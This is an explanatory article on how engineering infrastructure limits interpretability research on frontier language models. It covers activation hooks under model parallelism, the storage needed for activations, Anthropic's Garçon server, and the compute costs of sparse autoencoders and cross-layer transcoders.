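# Engineering infrastructure as a bottleneck on interpretability research at frontier scale

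## What interpretability research needs from a running model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network while it runs. Much of it now concerns large language models, which take in text and predict how it continues. Training produces such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. No programmer writes the model's rules, and a person who reads the weights learns almost nothing from them. Researchers instead record the intermediate numbers that the model computes between input and output, and try to work out what those numbers represent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives practical reasons for this work, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting their behavior in untested situations.

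The recording takes one processor and a few lines of code on a small model, but on the largest models it takes many processors, special software and sometimes petabytes of disk (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Some of the people who build such software think this engineering now limits what anyone can learn about the largest models more than any lack of ideas does. Whether they are right depends on details of how a model runs.

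### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The length of this vector is the model's width, which is 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 126 in this model. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their results to the vector. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every token that could come next.

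Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the vector from the lookup table plus everything the layers so far have added. All the layers communicate through it, which makes it the natural place to look, but many signals have to share its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the MLP neurons in the layers below outnumber those dimensions by about a hundred to one.

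An activation is a vector of numbers that a model computes at one point in its network while processing one token. Examples include the residual stream after layer 40, the output of that layer's attention block, and the 53,248 values inside its MLP. The software discards most activations within moments and reuses the memory for later layers, so researchers have to copy out the ones they want during the run.

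### Hooks and their uses

A hook does the copying. It is code attached to a point inside a model that copies or changes the activation passing through. PyTorch, the library in which developers write many language models, has hooks built in. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. At two bytes per weight it takes 16 GB, which fits comfortably on one data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of processor that runs these models). Saving its residual stream after the sixteenth layer takes this much code:

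```python
saved = []

def keep(module, inputs, output):
    hidden = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved.append(hidden.detach().cpu())

handle = model.model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(keep)
model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

PyTorch runs the function `keep` each time the layer finishes. For a 12-token prompt, `saved` will hold one block of 12 × 4,096 numbers. If the function returns a value, that value replaces the layer's output, and the rest of the model uses it. Returned values work the same way in PyTorch's `torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook`, which hooks every module at once and is meant only for debugging and profiling. Even on one GPU, these hooks run only at module boundaries, so they miss values that are created and discarded inside a module (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability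 for LLM Inference*).

Some researchers use activations to train probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property such as deception. Probes take little compute, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that they find correlations, so a probe can succeed on information that the model itself never uses. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs, so the hook has to write activations as well as read them.

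A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and it often matches a concept that a person can recognise. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has dimensions, which is meant to separate signals that share the same numbers. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an engineering post from an interpretability company, tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train an SAE on a small model, but a model with a trillion weights needs billions, and training the dictionary also takes more compute.

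### Why the same lines fail on a large model

At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB of memory. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 GB. A node is one server, usually holding four or eight GPUs, and even eight H100s have only 640 GB in total. Meta therefore ran the model on 16 H100s in two nodes, with tensor parallelism inside each node and pipeline parallelism between them. vLLM is a widely used open-source inference engine, which is software that runs a trained model fast for many requests at once. In its manual, *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends the same arrangement for any model too large for one node.

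Tensor parallelism splits the work within each layer. In a Llama MLP, vLLM cuts the first weight matrix by columns, so each GPU computes its own share of the inner values. It cuts the last matrix by rows, so each GPU produces a full-width vector containing only part of the sum. The GPUs then add their partial vectors in an exchange called an all-reduce, which gives each GPU the complete result. *TD-Pipe* (2025), a paper on fast inference, counts two such exchanges per layer, or 252 in a single pass through Llama 3.1 405B.

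A hook captures different values depending on where it sits relative to the all-reduce, which sums the GPUs' partial results. With eight GPUs, each GPU's hook on the inner values of the MLP gets only 6,656 of the 53,248 numbers. A hook between the last matrix and the all-reduce gets 16,384 numbers, which is the right shape, but the values are wrong because they are only one GPU's partial results. After the all-reduce the values are right, but all eight GPUs run the hook and save identical copies. In steering, if eight hooks each add a vector to the partial results, the sum includes that vector eight times. These mistakes may not produce an error message.

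Pipeline parallelism places whole layers on different GPUs or nodes. If the 126 layers are split across two nodes, a program on the first node can't attach a hook to layer 100, because that layer is on the second. The researcher has to install hooks in processes on both nodes and then match the results token by token.

Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in a layer with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism places these experts on separate GPUs, as vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment* describes. llm-d's *Multi-Node Wide Expert Parallelism*, a guide to serving models on clusters, explains that the router in DeepSeek's model picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and the software then sends the token to whichever GPUs hold them. A hook on one expert therefore receives only the tokens routed to it, about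 one in 32 if the load is even. The residual stream between layers is not split up this way, which is one more reason researchers prefer to read there.

Software can hide most of the work of handling activations split across GPUs. *FlexModel* (Choi, Asif and colleagues, 2023) describes a library that gathers the pieces of an activation from all the GPUs, runs the researcher's function once on the whole, and scatters the edited result back. On a 32-layer test network spread over four GPUs, a pass took 0.12 seconds without hooks and 0.40 seconds with a hook gathering activations at every layer. Also copying each activation to the computer's ordinary memory raised the time to 6.07 seconds, or 2.63 seconds with a faster kind of memory transfer.

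The test was harsh, since few experiments hook every layer, and it used a stand-in network, but the proportions are still useful. Reassembling the activations roughly tripled the running time, while moving them off the GPU the slow way multiplied it by nearly fifty. Choi and colleagues write that work with large models brings "many painful lessons in distributed systems", and that researchers without that training are at a disadvantage or cannot contribute at all, though they do not estimate how many researchers this affects.

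### Prefill, decode and shared batches

Fast engines add another complication. A model runs in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, and a hook on one layer receives a block with one row per token. In decode, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, and the same hook fires for every token with a single row. Prefill keeps a GPU's arithmetic units busy, while decode mostly waits for memory, because writing one token with Llama 3.1 405B requires the GPUs to read all 810 GB of weights. A single read can serve a hundred requests, so an engine that writes a hundred answers in parallel produces far more tokens on the same hardware.

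Engines such as vLLM and SGLang merge requests into shared batches. Requests arrive at different times and their answers differ in length, so the engines let new ones join and finished ones leave while the batch is running. A hook then receives rows from unrelated prompts in one block, and separating them by request was a good part of the work Goodfire describes.

GPU memory is also tight. An engine caches some of the attention block's results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In the 30-billion-weight Llama that *TD-Pipe* uses as its example, this cache takes 1.52 MB per token, or about 178 GB for 400 requests of 300 tokens each. Activations that a researcher keeps on the GPU leave less room for the cache, so the engine can serve fewer requests at a time.

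Not every project has to deal with both phases. Training an SAE on existing text requires only prefill. A probe that monitors a live conversation has to work during decode, and so does a steering vector that modifies the answer as the model generates it.

### How much data comes out

One multiplication gives the size of a set of activations:

**bytes = tokens × layers × points read per layer × width × bytes per number**

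Saving the residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B once per layer, at two bytes per number, takes 126 × 1 × 16,384 × 2 = 4,128,768 bytes per token, or about 4.1 MB. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the same layer count and width as Meta. The model's weights take up 810 GB, so the saved activations take more space than the model after about 196,000 tokens.

A limit of 196,000 tokens doesn't allow much text. Meta's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, so 196,000 tokens are about 770,000 characters, the length of a longish novel, and take up less than a megabyte as text. Llama 3.1 accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so two prompts of that length would exceed the limit.

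The same sum for the whole family, with all weights and activations at two bytes per number:

| Model | Layers | Width | Weights | Residual stream per token | Tokens that equal the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 16 GB | 0.26 MB | 61,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 140 GB | 1.31 MB | 107,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 810 GB | 4.13 MB | 196,000 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the weights grow about fiftyfold but the activations per token grow only sixteenfold. The number of tokens matters more than the storage per token, and the researcher has some choice in it, as in most of the other factors. A single layer of the 405B model produces 33 KB per token, so a billion tokens take 33 TB, which a well-funded university group could manage. All 126 layers take 4.1 PB. Reading the outputs of the attention block and the MLP as well triples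 that figure. For the inner values of the MLP, the width in the formula is 53,248, so these values alone take 13.4 MB per token across all layers.

The storage system Meta used to train Llama 3 had a capacity of 240 PB across 7,500 servers and could sustain 2 TB per second. At that rate, writing 4.1 PB takes about 35 minutes, compared with 24 days on a disk that writes 2 GB per second. Even Meta's system could not have held one layer's residual stream for all 15.6 trillion training tokens, which would fill 511 PB, more than twice its capacity.

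A group without enough disk space to store activations can rerun the model whenever it needs them, or train its probe or dictionary on them as the model produces them and then discard them. Rerunning the model uses more GPU time.

### What the bottleneck claim says

Work on a large model therefore draws on four resources. *Access* here means white-box access, the ability to read or change the model's internals. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Llama, but only the developer holds the weights of a closed model, and outsiders normally have black-box access, which lets them send inputs and see outputs. *Hooks* here means the software that reads and changes the internals of a model split over many GPUs, fast enough to be practical. *Storage* holds what the hooks copy. *Compute* runs the model and trains whatever researchers build on its activations.

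A shortage of any of these can determine which model gets studied. *Context is Key* (2024), a benchmark for forecasting with the help of text, is an example from outside interpretability. It left Llama 3.1 405B out of its tests of one method because a single test item would have needed more than 24 H100s, which the researchers did not have. It also left out GPT-4o, a closed model, because the method's code had to load the weights itself. Software was partly responsible for the Llama exclusion too, since Meta ran the same model on 16 H100s and the researchers attributed the problem to the memory that the method's code required.

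Infrastructure is the bottleneck only if better access, hooks, storage or compute would lead the same people, with the same ideas, to do different research. It can take a lot of time or money without being the bottleneck. For example, a team may spend two months on an extraction pipeline and then publish what it would have published anyway. Infrastructure also isn't the bottleneck when an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU would have answered the question just as well.

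Yu and colleagues argue that practitioners already want internal signals from their models, but that few use them in real time because of "system infrastructure that was never designed to support it". They support this with a list of uses, such as monitoring and steering, but not with a survey of practitioners, and they have built a tool to provide the missing infrastructure. Goodfire calls infrastructure one of the pillars of interpretability, alongside research, in a post that ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Both may well be right, but their claims about infrastructure need evidence from people with less to gain.

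The most serious alternative explanation for research that nobody has done is that the methods are weak, in which case better infrastructure would mostly produce more doubtful results. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. They add that SAEs trained on general text tend to lack good features for refusing harmful requests, and that the field has no satisfactory definition of a feature. But they also list the expense of applying SAEs to large models among the method's limits, and say that much larger dictionaries would reduce the errors. Some of the apparent weakness may therefore come from a shortage of compute, but not all of it, because a dictionary that keeps growing would eventually have one entry per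 data point and explain nothing.

There may be too few researchers, in which case good tools would go unused. This explanation is hard to separate from the complaint of Choi and colleagues, since a scientist who cannot program a cluster could be helped by better software or by a colleague who can. The useful evidence is whether people who were previously shut out begin to publish work on large models after a tool appears.

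Secrecy is the remaining rival explanation. A developer may have excellent hooks but give no outsider access to them, and better engineering would not change that. A lack of outside access is an infrastructure problem if the developer would admit researchers but has no safe way to do so, and a secrecy problem if it has the means but declines. Secrecy also makes every other explanation harder to assess, because outsiders can't distinguish work that a company has kept to itself from work that nobody could do.

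## Garçon, Anthropic's server for examining its own models

In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic described Garçon, the software the company's staff used to read the internals of its language models. They published the description as a companion to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is a short engineering article with no findings about models, but people who build interpretability tools still refer to Garçon's design.

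### The problem with notebooks

Researchers did much of this work in notebooks such as Jupyter or Colab, where code runs a piece at a time and the results appear underneath. This is convenient with a small model, because the notebook and the model are part of the same program and a PyTorch hook can reach every part of the model. A model spread over several machines is mostly outside that program, and Elhage and colleagues saw "no obvious way to translate that workflow" to models of that size.

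The team doesn't name the models it had in mind. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an Anthropic paper from the same month, lists models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest takes 104 GB. That is more than the 80 GB on the biggest Nvidia GPU then on sale, but a server with eight GPUs could hold it. So the team was probably building partly for future models, and its stated aim was a tool for any model Anthropic might train.

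### A request, step by step

A researcher launches a server by specifying a name and the location of a saved model. Garçon works out the model's configuration and the number of GPUs. The researcher then connects from a notebook or script and gets back an object that represents the remote model. Researchers can also launch servers from inside a notebook, and these shut down after an hour without use so that forgotten experiments don't keep GPUs occupied.

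Next the researcher picks a place in the model. Garçon names the points where it can read or change an activation, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` for the inner values of one MLP. It calls these "probe points" and the code attached to them "probes". These probes are hooks, not the small classifiers usually called probes.

The hook itself is an ordinary Python function. It receives the activation and a "save context", an object in which it can keep data. As in PyTorch, a returned value replaces the activation, so the same mechanism can measure a neuron or switch it off by setting it to zero. Here is a small example in Garçon's style, which records the length of one activation vector for each token:

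```python
rmodel = garcon.connect("demo")

def lengths(save_ctx, tensor):
    save_ctx.lengths = tensor.norm(dim=-1)

point = rmodel.probe_points["layers.40.mlp.post_activation"]
rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[point.probe(lengths)])
result = rmodel.recordings()
```

When the researcher calls `forward`, Garçon converts the function into bytes with the cloudpickle library, sends it to the server and runs the model with the hook attached. `recordings` then fetches whatever the hook saved under the point's name. Researchers can also run the model backwards to get gradients, which measure how much a small change at each point would affect a quantity they choose. Another call returns the model's weights.

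### Inside the server

The server runs one process per GPU. One process, rank 0, listens for requests and broadcasts each one to the others. All the processes then carry out the request at the same time, and rank 0 gathers any results and sends them back.

Each GPU waits for the others at every all-reduce, so if one process skipped a request, the rest would hang. Garçon avoids this by broadcasting every request to all the processes. Broadcasting also means researchers don't need to know how the model is laid out across machines. To get activations from layers 4 and 60, a researcher gives two names, and Garçon finds the right machines and moves the data.

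Elhage and colleagues put the whole implementation at only around 1,000 lines of code, but they note that it builds heavily on Anthropic's existing infrastructure. The company already had software to split a model over GPUs, pass data between them and load saved models from shared storage. A group without that software would have had to write far more code.

### Reducing data before it leaves the server

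To use hooks of this kind, a researcher has to decide what to save, run the model and then collect the results. Elhage and colleagues considered the simpler approach of saving everything and looking through it afterwards, but rejected it because it would produce too much data.

The 52-billion-weight model has 64 layers and a width of 8,192. Its MLPs are four times as wide, which makes 32,768 neurons per layer and about 2.1 million in all. At two bytes each, saving the neurons' activations alone would take 4.2 MB per token, or 34 GB for one prompt of the maximum length, 8,192 tokens. Garçon therefore saves only what a researcher specifies in a hook, and a researcher who later wants something else has to run the model again.

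Often even a single activation is more than the researcher needs. For a prompt of that length, the residual stream after one layer is 134 MB, but the last token's vector alone, or just the length of each token's vector, fits in 16 KB. Because the researcher's function runs on the server, it can compute the smaller result there and send only that.

The server can also keep and update results from one pass to the next. For example, to find out what each neuron responds to, Elhage and colleagues run many texts from the training data, potentially millions, through the model and look for the tokens that activate that neuron most strongly. A hook on each MLP keeps a table of the ten highest activations so far for every neuron in that layer. After each new batch of texts, the hook replaces any entries that the new values exceed and discards the other new values.

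To see what this saves, suppose there are a million 1,000-token texts and each table entry takes ten bytes, two for the activation and eight to record which token in which text produced it.

| | Sending every activation | Sending the finished tables |
|---|---|---|
| Values sent per neuron | 1 billion | 10, with their locations |
| Total for 2.1 million neurons | 4.2 PB | 210 MB |
| Time over a 10-gigabit network link | 39 days | 0.2 seconds |

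The tables are 20 million times smaller than the full set of activations. They also stay the same size as the researcher adds texts, while the full set grows.

Sending every activation back would take about thirty times as long as running the model. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a billion tokens need about 10²⁰ operations. Eight Nvidia A100s, the usual data-centre GPU in 2021, would finish in about 29 hours at 40% of their rated speed. Elhage and colleagues say that this kind of job would be "orders of magnitude slower" without reduction on the server, which is a slightly larger gap than this estimate gives. The real gap may be larger than the estimate because a notebook would probably struggle to take in data as fast as the link could deliver it.

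This approach requires researchers to know in advance which summary they want. It works for a top-ten list or an average, but is much less useful for training a sparse autoencoder, which requires the full vectors from a very large number of tokens, preferably in random order.

### What the team gained

By the end of 2021, Anthropic's interpretability team was using Garçon for "essentially all" of its work, according to Elhage and colleagues, and other teams were using it for occasional exploration. The interpretability team used it even for models small enough to run inside a notebook, partly because it gave every model the same interface and partly because it shortened "time to first plot", a Julia programmers' term for the wait before a first result. Loading a model onto a GPU is slow, and a server that keeps a popular model loaded removes that wait.

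In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) timed four public libraries on Llama 3.1 8B. Loading the model took between 5 and 21 seconds, and the experiment itself took about a third of a second. Loading time grew almost in proportion to the size of the model. A researcher who tries one small idea after another would spend most of the waiting time on loading the model.

It is harder to tell whether Garçon changed what the team could discover. Elhage and colleagues don't report how much time it saved or which experiments would have been impossible without it. In the paper they released with it, they worked out the main theory on models with at most two layers and no MLPs, which are small enough to run easily in a notebook.

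A better candidate is *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which came six months later and tested a change to the MLP meant to make neurons easier to understand. According to passages quoted in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a reader's summary of the paper, human evaluators read about 20 snippets of text that strongly activated each neuron and judged whether the neuron had an obvious meaning. The models ranged from one layer to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. The top-ten hook finds such snippets in models that large, and the team used Garçon for nearly everything, so it very likely used Garçon here.

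The evaluators read snippets for 60 neurons from the unmodified version of each model. The largest model had about two million neurons. Software could rank texts for all of them in a day or so, but people had to read the snippets, and some of the evaluators were the paper's authors. In this study, reading time limited the number of neurons evaluated more than infrastructure did.

### What outsiders could copy

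Anthropic did not release Garçon's code with the article. Elhage and colleagues say the implementation is "very tied" to the company's model code and infrastructure, and invite people at other labs to get in touch if they want to build something similar. This seems to imply, though they don't say so, that outsiders could copy the idea but would have had little use for the code.

Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, later created TransformerLens, an open-source library whose core features, he writes, were "heavily inspired" by Garçon. But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues class TransformerLens among the tools for local experiments, which run on the researcher's own hardware. It lets researchers attach functions to named points in a model, as Garçon did, but lacks the shared server that Garçon provided for working with models spread over many machines, which was its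 main purpose. Others had to rebuild that part, and as late as April 2026 the developers of *vLLM-Lens*, a tool for reading activations from open-weight models on several nodes, wrote that they had a "Garcon style interface in the works".

Garçon's design also appears to depend on trusting its users. It runs any Python function that a user sends. This makes it flexible, because nobody has to foresee which measurements a researcher will want, but such a function can presumably do anything the server process can do, including reading files. Garçon also returns weights on request. These choices are reasonable when all the users work for the company that owns the model, but they would be unsuitable for outside auditors if the company wanted to keep its weights secret.

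Published accounts differ on whether colleagues can share a Garçon server. Elhage and colleagues say that several users can, because Garçon keeps a separate set of saved data for each connection. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that running arbitrary code makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. Their own system avoids the need for separate copies by accepting a description of the experiment instead of arbitrary code. The two accounts are compatible if "unsafe" means unsafe for users who don't trust one another. Separate storage stops colleagues from accidentally overwriting each other's results, but it probably wouldn't stop a function written to interfere with them.

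### Anthropic's later job adverts

Job adverts give some idea of what happened to Garçon afterwards. In an early version of *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, from around the start of 2024, Anthropic called superposition, where many signals share the same neurons or dimensions, the main obstacle to understanding language models. It wrote that superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge", and based this optimism on its recent work with feature dictionaries.

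A later version lists representative projects for the job, including building Garçon and building a pipeline to collect and shuffle petabytes of activations. The pipeline was on a far larger scale than the experiments Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, which handled tens of gigabytes. By then Anthropic had found millions of features in one of its production models, and training dictionaries of this kind requires the raw activation vectors.

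In March 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* (2026) still listed Garçon among its projects. By then the team ran its own customised inference stack, which could edit activations during a forward pass, and was applying its methods to frontier models in safety audits with deadlines. Anthropic wrote that "engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck" as its research has matured.

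A company hiring engineers has an incentive to say this, and the advert gives no example of a study that had to wait. But if Anthropic's researchers are short of something, secrecy towards outsiders can't be the cause, because they work for the company that holds the weights.

However, access may be getting more complicated for Anthropic's own researchers. *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, another Anthropic job advert from 2026, describes a new infrastructure effort within the team. One of its projects is a "hardened research environment" for experiments on frontier weights, and the engineer is expected to make deep access to models secure by default without slowing researchers down. Anthropic doesn't say why it started this work, but a likely reason is that the weights have become far more valuable since 2021, and a server that runs whatever its users send is harder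 to defend, even when all of them are staff.

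## The compute cost of feature dictionaries and circuit tracing

Training a feature dictionary requires full activation vectors rather than the short summaries that Garçon's hooks return. Collecting those vectors and training on them began to take a lot of compute once Anthropic moved from very small models to one it sold to customers.

### One layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

That model was Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model in early 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on it. Their team had applied the method to a one-layer transformer eight months earlier, and a major worry was that it would not be feasible on a large model.

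The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Scaling Monosemanticity* read one activation per token, the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose the residual stream partly to save compute, since it is narrower than the inside of an MLP and a narrower input makes a smaller SAE. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to hold abstract concepts. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size, so outsiders can't work out how much compute the training took.

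| Features in the dictionary | Dead at the end of training | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

A dead feature here is one that did not fire on any of 10 million sample tokens. By that count, the largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only 11 times as many live ones. Some dead features may represent concepts too rare to appear in a sample of that size, though Templeton and colleagues thought better training might reduce the number of dead features.

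The live features showed some of the model's intermediate steps. When Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the five features with the most effect on its answer stood for Bryant, California, capital cities, Los Angeles and the Lakers. On some other prompts, the team found only features tied to the wording of the input or output. They suspected the interesting steps on those prompts happened in earlier or later layers, which these SAEs did not cover.

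### Why compute grows faster than the dictionary

An SAE has two weight matrices, an encoder that measures how strongly each feature is present in an activation and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from those features. Training compares each activation vector with every feature in the dictionary, including the great majority that are absent. The arithmetic per vector therefore grows with the number of features, and total compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps.

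A bigger dictionary also needs more training steps. Its extra features represent rarer concepts, and an SAE presumably has to see a concept some number of times before it learns a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues reason that, if so, the data required grows in proportion to the number of features. Doubling the dictionary would then double both the compute per step and the number of steps, quadrupling the total compute. They also estimate that a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features, 85 times as many as their largest had.

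The dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B are public, so we can estimate how much compute its feature dictionaries would take. A billion-feature SAE on one layer would have two matrices of a billion by 16,384, or 33 trillion weights. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If each of the rarest concepts has to appear a hundred times in the training data, which is a guess, the SAE needs 100 billion tokens and about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. By the same rule, Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model. One layer's dictionary would take about half as much compute as the model did, and dictionaries for all 126 layers would take about 65 times as much.

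### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Neighbouring tokens in a document are usually about the same topic, so their activations are similar. If a training batch holds 4,096 vectors in their original order and each document is 1,000 tokens long, the whole batch comes from about four documents, and that training step skews the dictionary towards their topics. Researchers avoid this by shuffling the vectors first. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing*, a later Anthropic paper, that skipping the shuffle made their results significantly worse, although they suspect a partial shuffle would be enough.

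Shuffling is easy when the data fits in memory. Anthropic's 2024 post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes what happens when it doesn't. The team had 100 TB of activations to shuffle, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the post by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com.

Its first method divided the output into chunks and read the entire dataset once for each chunk, keeping only the vectors that belonged in that chunk. If each chunk is 100 GB, small enough to fit in one server's memory, a 100 TB dataset has 1,000 chunks, so the servers read 100 PB in all. At a combined 100 GB per second, that takes nearly 12 days. The time grows with the square of the dataset's size, because a dataset ten times as large has ten times as many chunks and each reading takes ten times as long.

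The team replaced this with a shuffle in several passes. In outline, a two-pass version works like this:

```python
# Pass 1: deal the vectors into piles at random
for vector in read_everything():
    append_to_pile(random.randrange(1000), vector)

# Pass 2: shuffle each pile in memory
for pile in range(1000):
    vectors = load_pile(pile)
    random.shuffle(vectors)
    save(pile, vectors)
```

The first pass leaves about 100 GB in each pile, so the second pass can load a whole pile and shuffle it in memory. The final order is as random as if one computer had shuffled all the data at once. The servers read and write the data twice, moving 400 TB in total, which takes a little over an hour at the same speed.

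If a petabyte or more of data is dealt into a thousand piles, each pile is too big to load, and dealing into far more piles at once results in many small, slow writes. An extra pass solves this by dealing each pile into a thousand smaller ones. This raises the limit from 100 TB to 100 PB but requires reading and writing the data one more time.

Strad's *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability* summarises a recorded discussion among the people who did this work. Shuffling took up more and more of the time their experiments needed, and they eventually decided that a redesign was worth the delay. This is good evidence that infrastructure held up research at Anthropic, though only for a limited time. To fix the problem, the team needed engineers with time to write a better shuffle, not a new idea about neural networks.

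Once the dictionaries were finished, the team needed example texts for each feature, as it had for each neuron with Garçon, but now it had to search 100 million data points for examples of millions of features. This also took several passes, in which machines searched separate parts of the data and then merged their results.

### What circuit tracing adds

An SAE shows which concepts are present at one point in a model, but not how the model gets from one concept to the next. To trace those steps, Ameisen and colleagues (March 2025) used a different kind of dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An ordinary transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. In a CLT, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. A CLT can therefore use one feature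 to represent a concept that persists through ten layers, where ten separate transcoders might use ten.

In symbols, the prediction for layer ℓ is

**output(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)**

where a(k) lists the strengths of the features at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) is the block of decoder weights that carries them to layer ℓ.

"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" describes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with up to 10 million features trained on an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest runs used about 3 billion and 16 billion tokens, respectively. When the largest CLT for the 18-layer model replaced that model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same in half of the test cases, which excluded easy cases where the original model was more than 80% confident.

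To study one prompt, researchers add a correction at every layer for the errors of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), so that the final output matches the original model's exactly. They also hold the model's attention patterns fixed. The influence of one feature on another can then be calculated with simple arithmetic, and software can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node contributed to later ones. Because attention is fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

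In one case, Haiku added 36 and 59. Its graph showed one set of paths estimating the size of the sum and another working out the last digit, which combined to give 95. To test this, the team suppressed the features for the 6 in 36. The model then answered 98, keeping the same tens digit but ending in the last digit of 9 + 9. This supported the graph's separation of the two parts of the answer, although the team warns against reading much into the exact digit.

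### What a cross-layer transcoder costs

Anthropic doesn't report how much compute the Haiku CLTs took, but Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed for similar ones on two open-weight Google models. The last two columns below are calculated from the models' published dimensions (26 layers and a width of 2,304 for the smaller, 42 layers and a width of 3,584 for the larger), assuming two bytes per stored number.

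| Model | CLT features | Training tokens | H100 hours | Weights in the CLT | Activations to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | 67 billion | 0.24 PB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | 400 billion | 1.8 PB |

The second CLT would have about as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, while the model it is meant to explain has 9 billion. At an assumed $2.50 per H100 hour, training it would still cost less than $10,000, which many university groups could afford.

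The other requirements are harder to meet. Training stores each weight with its gradient and two running averages, which typically take 16 bytes in total, so this CLT would fill the memory of about 80 H100s before it processed any data. Training on 80 H100s would take two days. The group would also need nearly 2 PB of disk to store activations, unless it ran Gemma alongside the training and discarded activations as it went. Ameisen and colleagues stored their activations on a distributed file system.

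The GPUs also need a fast network between them. In Anthropic's setup, each GPU holds some of the features and computes those features' contributions to the prediction for every layer, and an all-reduce sums the contributions across GPUs. Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic as it would for a set of separate transcoders, but the network traffic is higher by a factor equal to the number of layers. A group could rent enough GPU hours for a CLT and still lack a cluster with a fast enough network, or anyone who could program it.

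Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on Haiku had six times as many features as the one for Gemma 2 9B and trained on about five times as many tokens. If Haiku had the same dimensions as Gemma 2 9B, the run would have taken about 120,000 H100 hours. Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions, so this estimate could be far off.

After training, people have to read the graphs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and automatic pruning still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Anthropic's researchers then group related features by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried could cover all the groupings they needed. They estimated that understanding one graph takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

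Reading a thousand graphs at three hours each would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Training the 9B model's CLT would take two days on a suitable cluster. In a study of many prompts, software that could read graphs would therefore save most of the total time, while a faster cluster would save very little. Anthropic has suggested that AI might help read the graphs.

### Why deeper models cost more

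In a model with L layers, the CLT features at layer 1 need a block of decoder weights for each of the L layers. Those at layer 2 need L − 1 blocks, and those at the last layer need one. The total is

**L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1) / 2**

If the number of features per layer stays the same, the weights in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grow roughly with the square of the model's depth, while separate transcoders for a model with L layers need only L blocks of weights. Each block also gets larger as the model gets wider.

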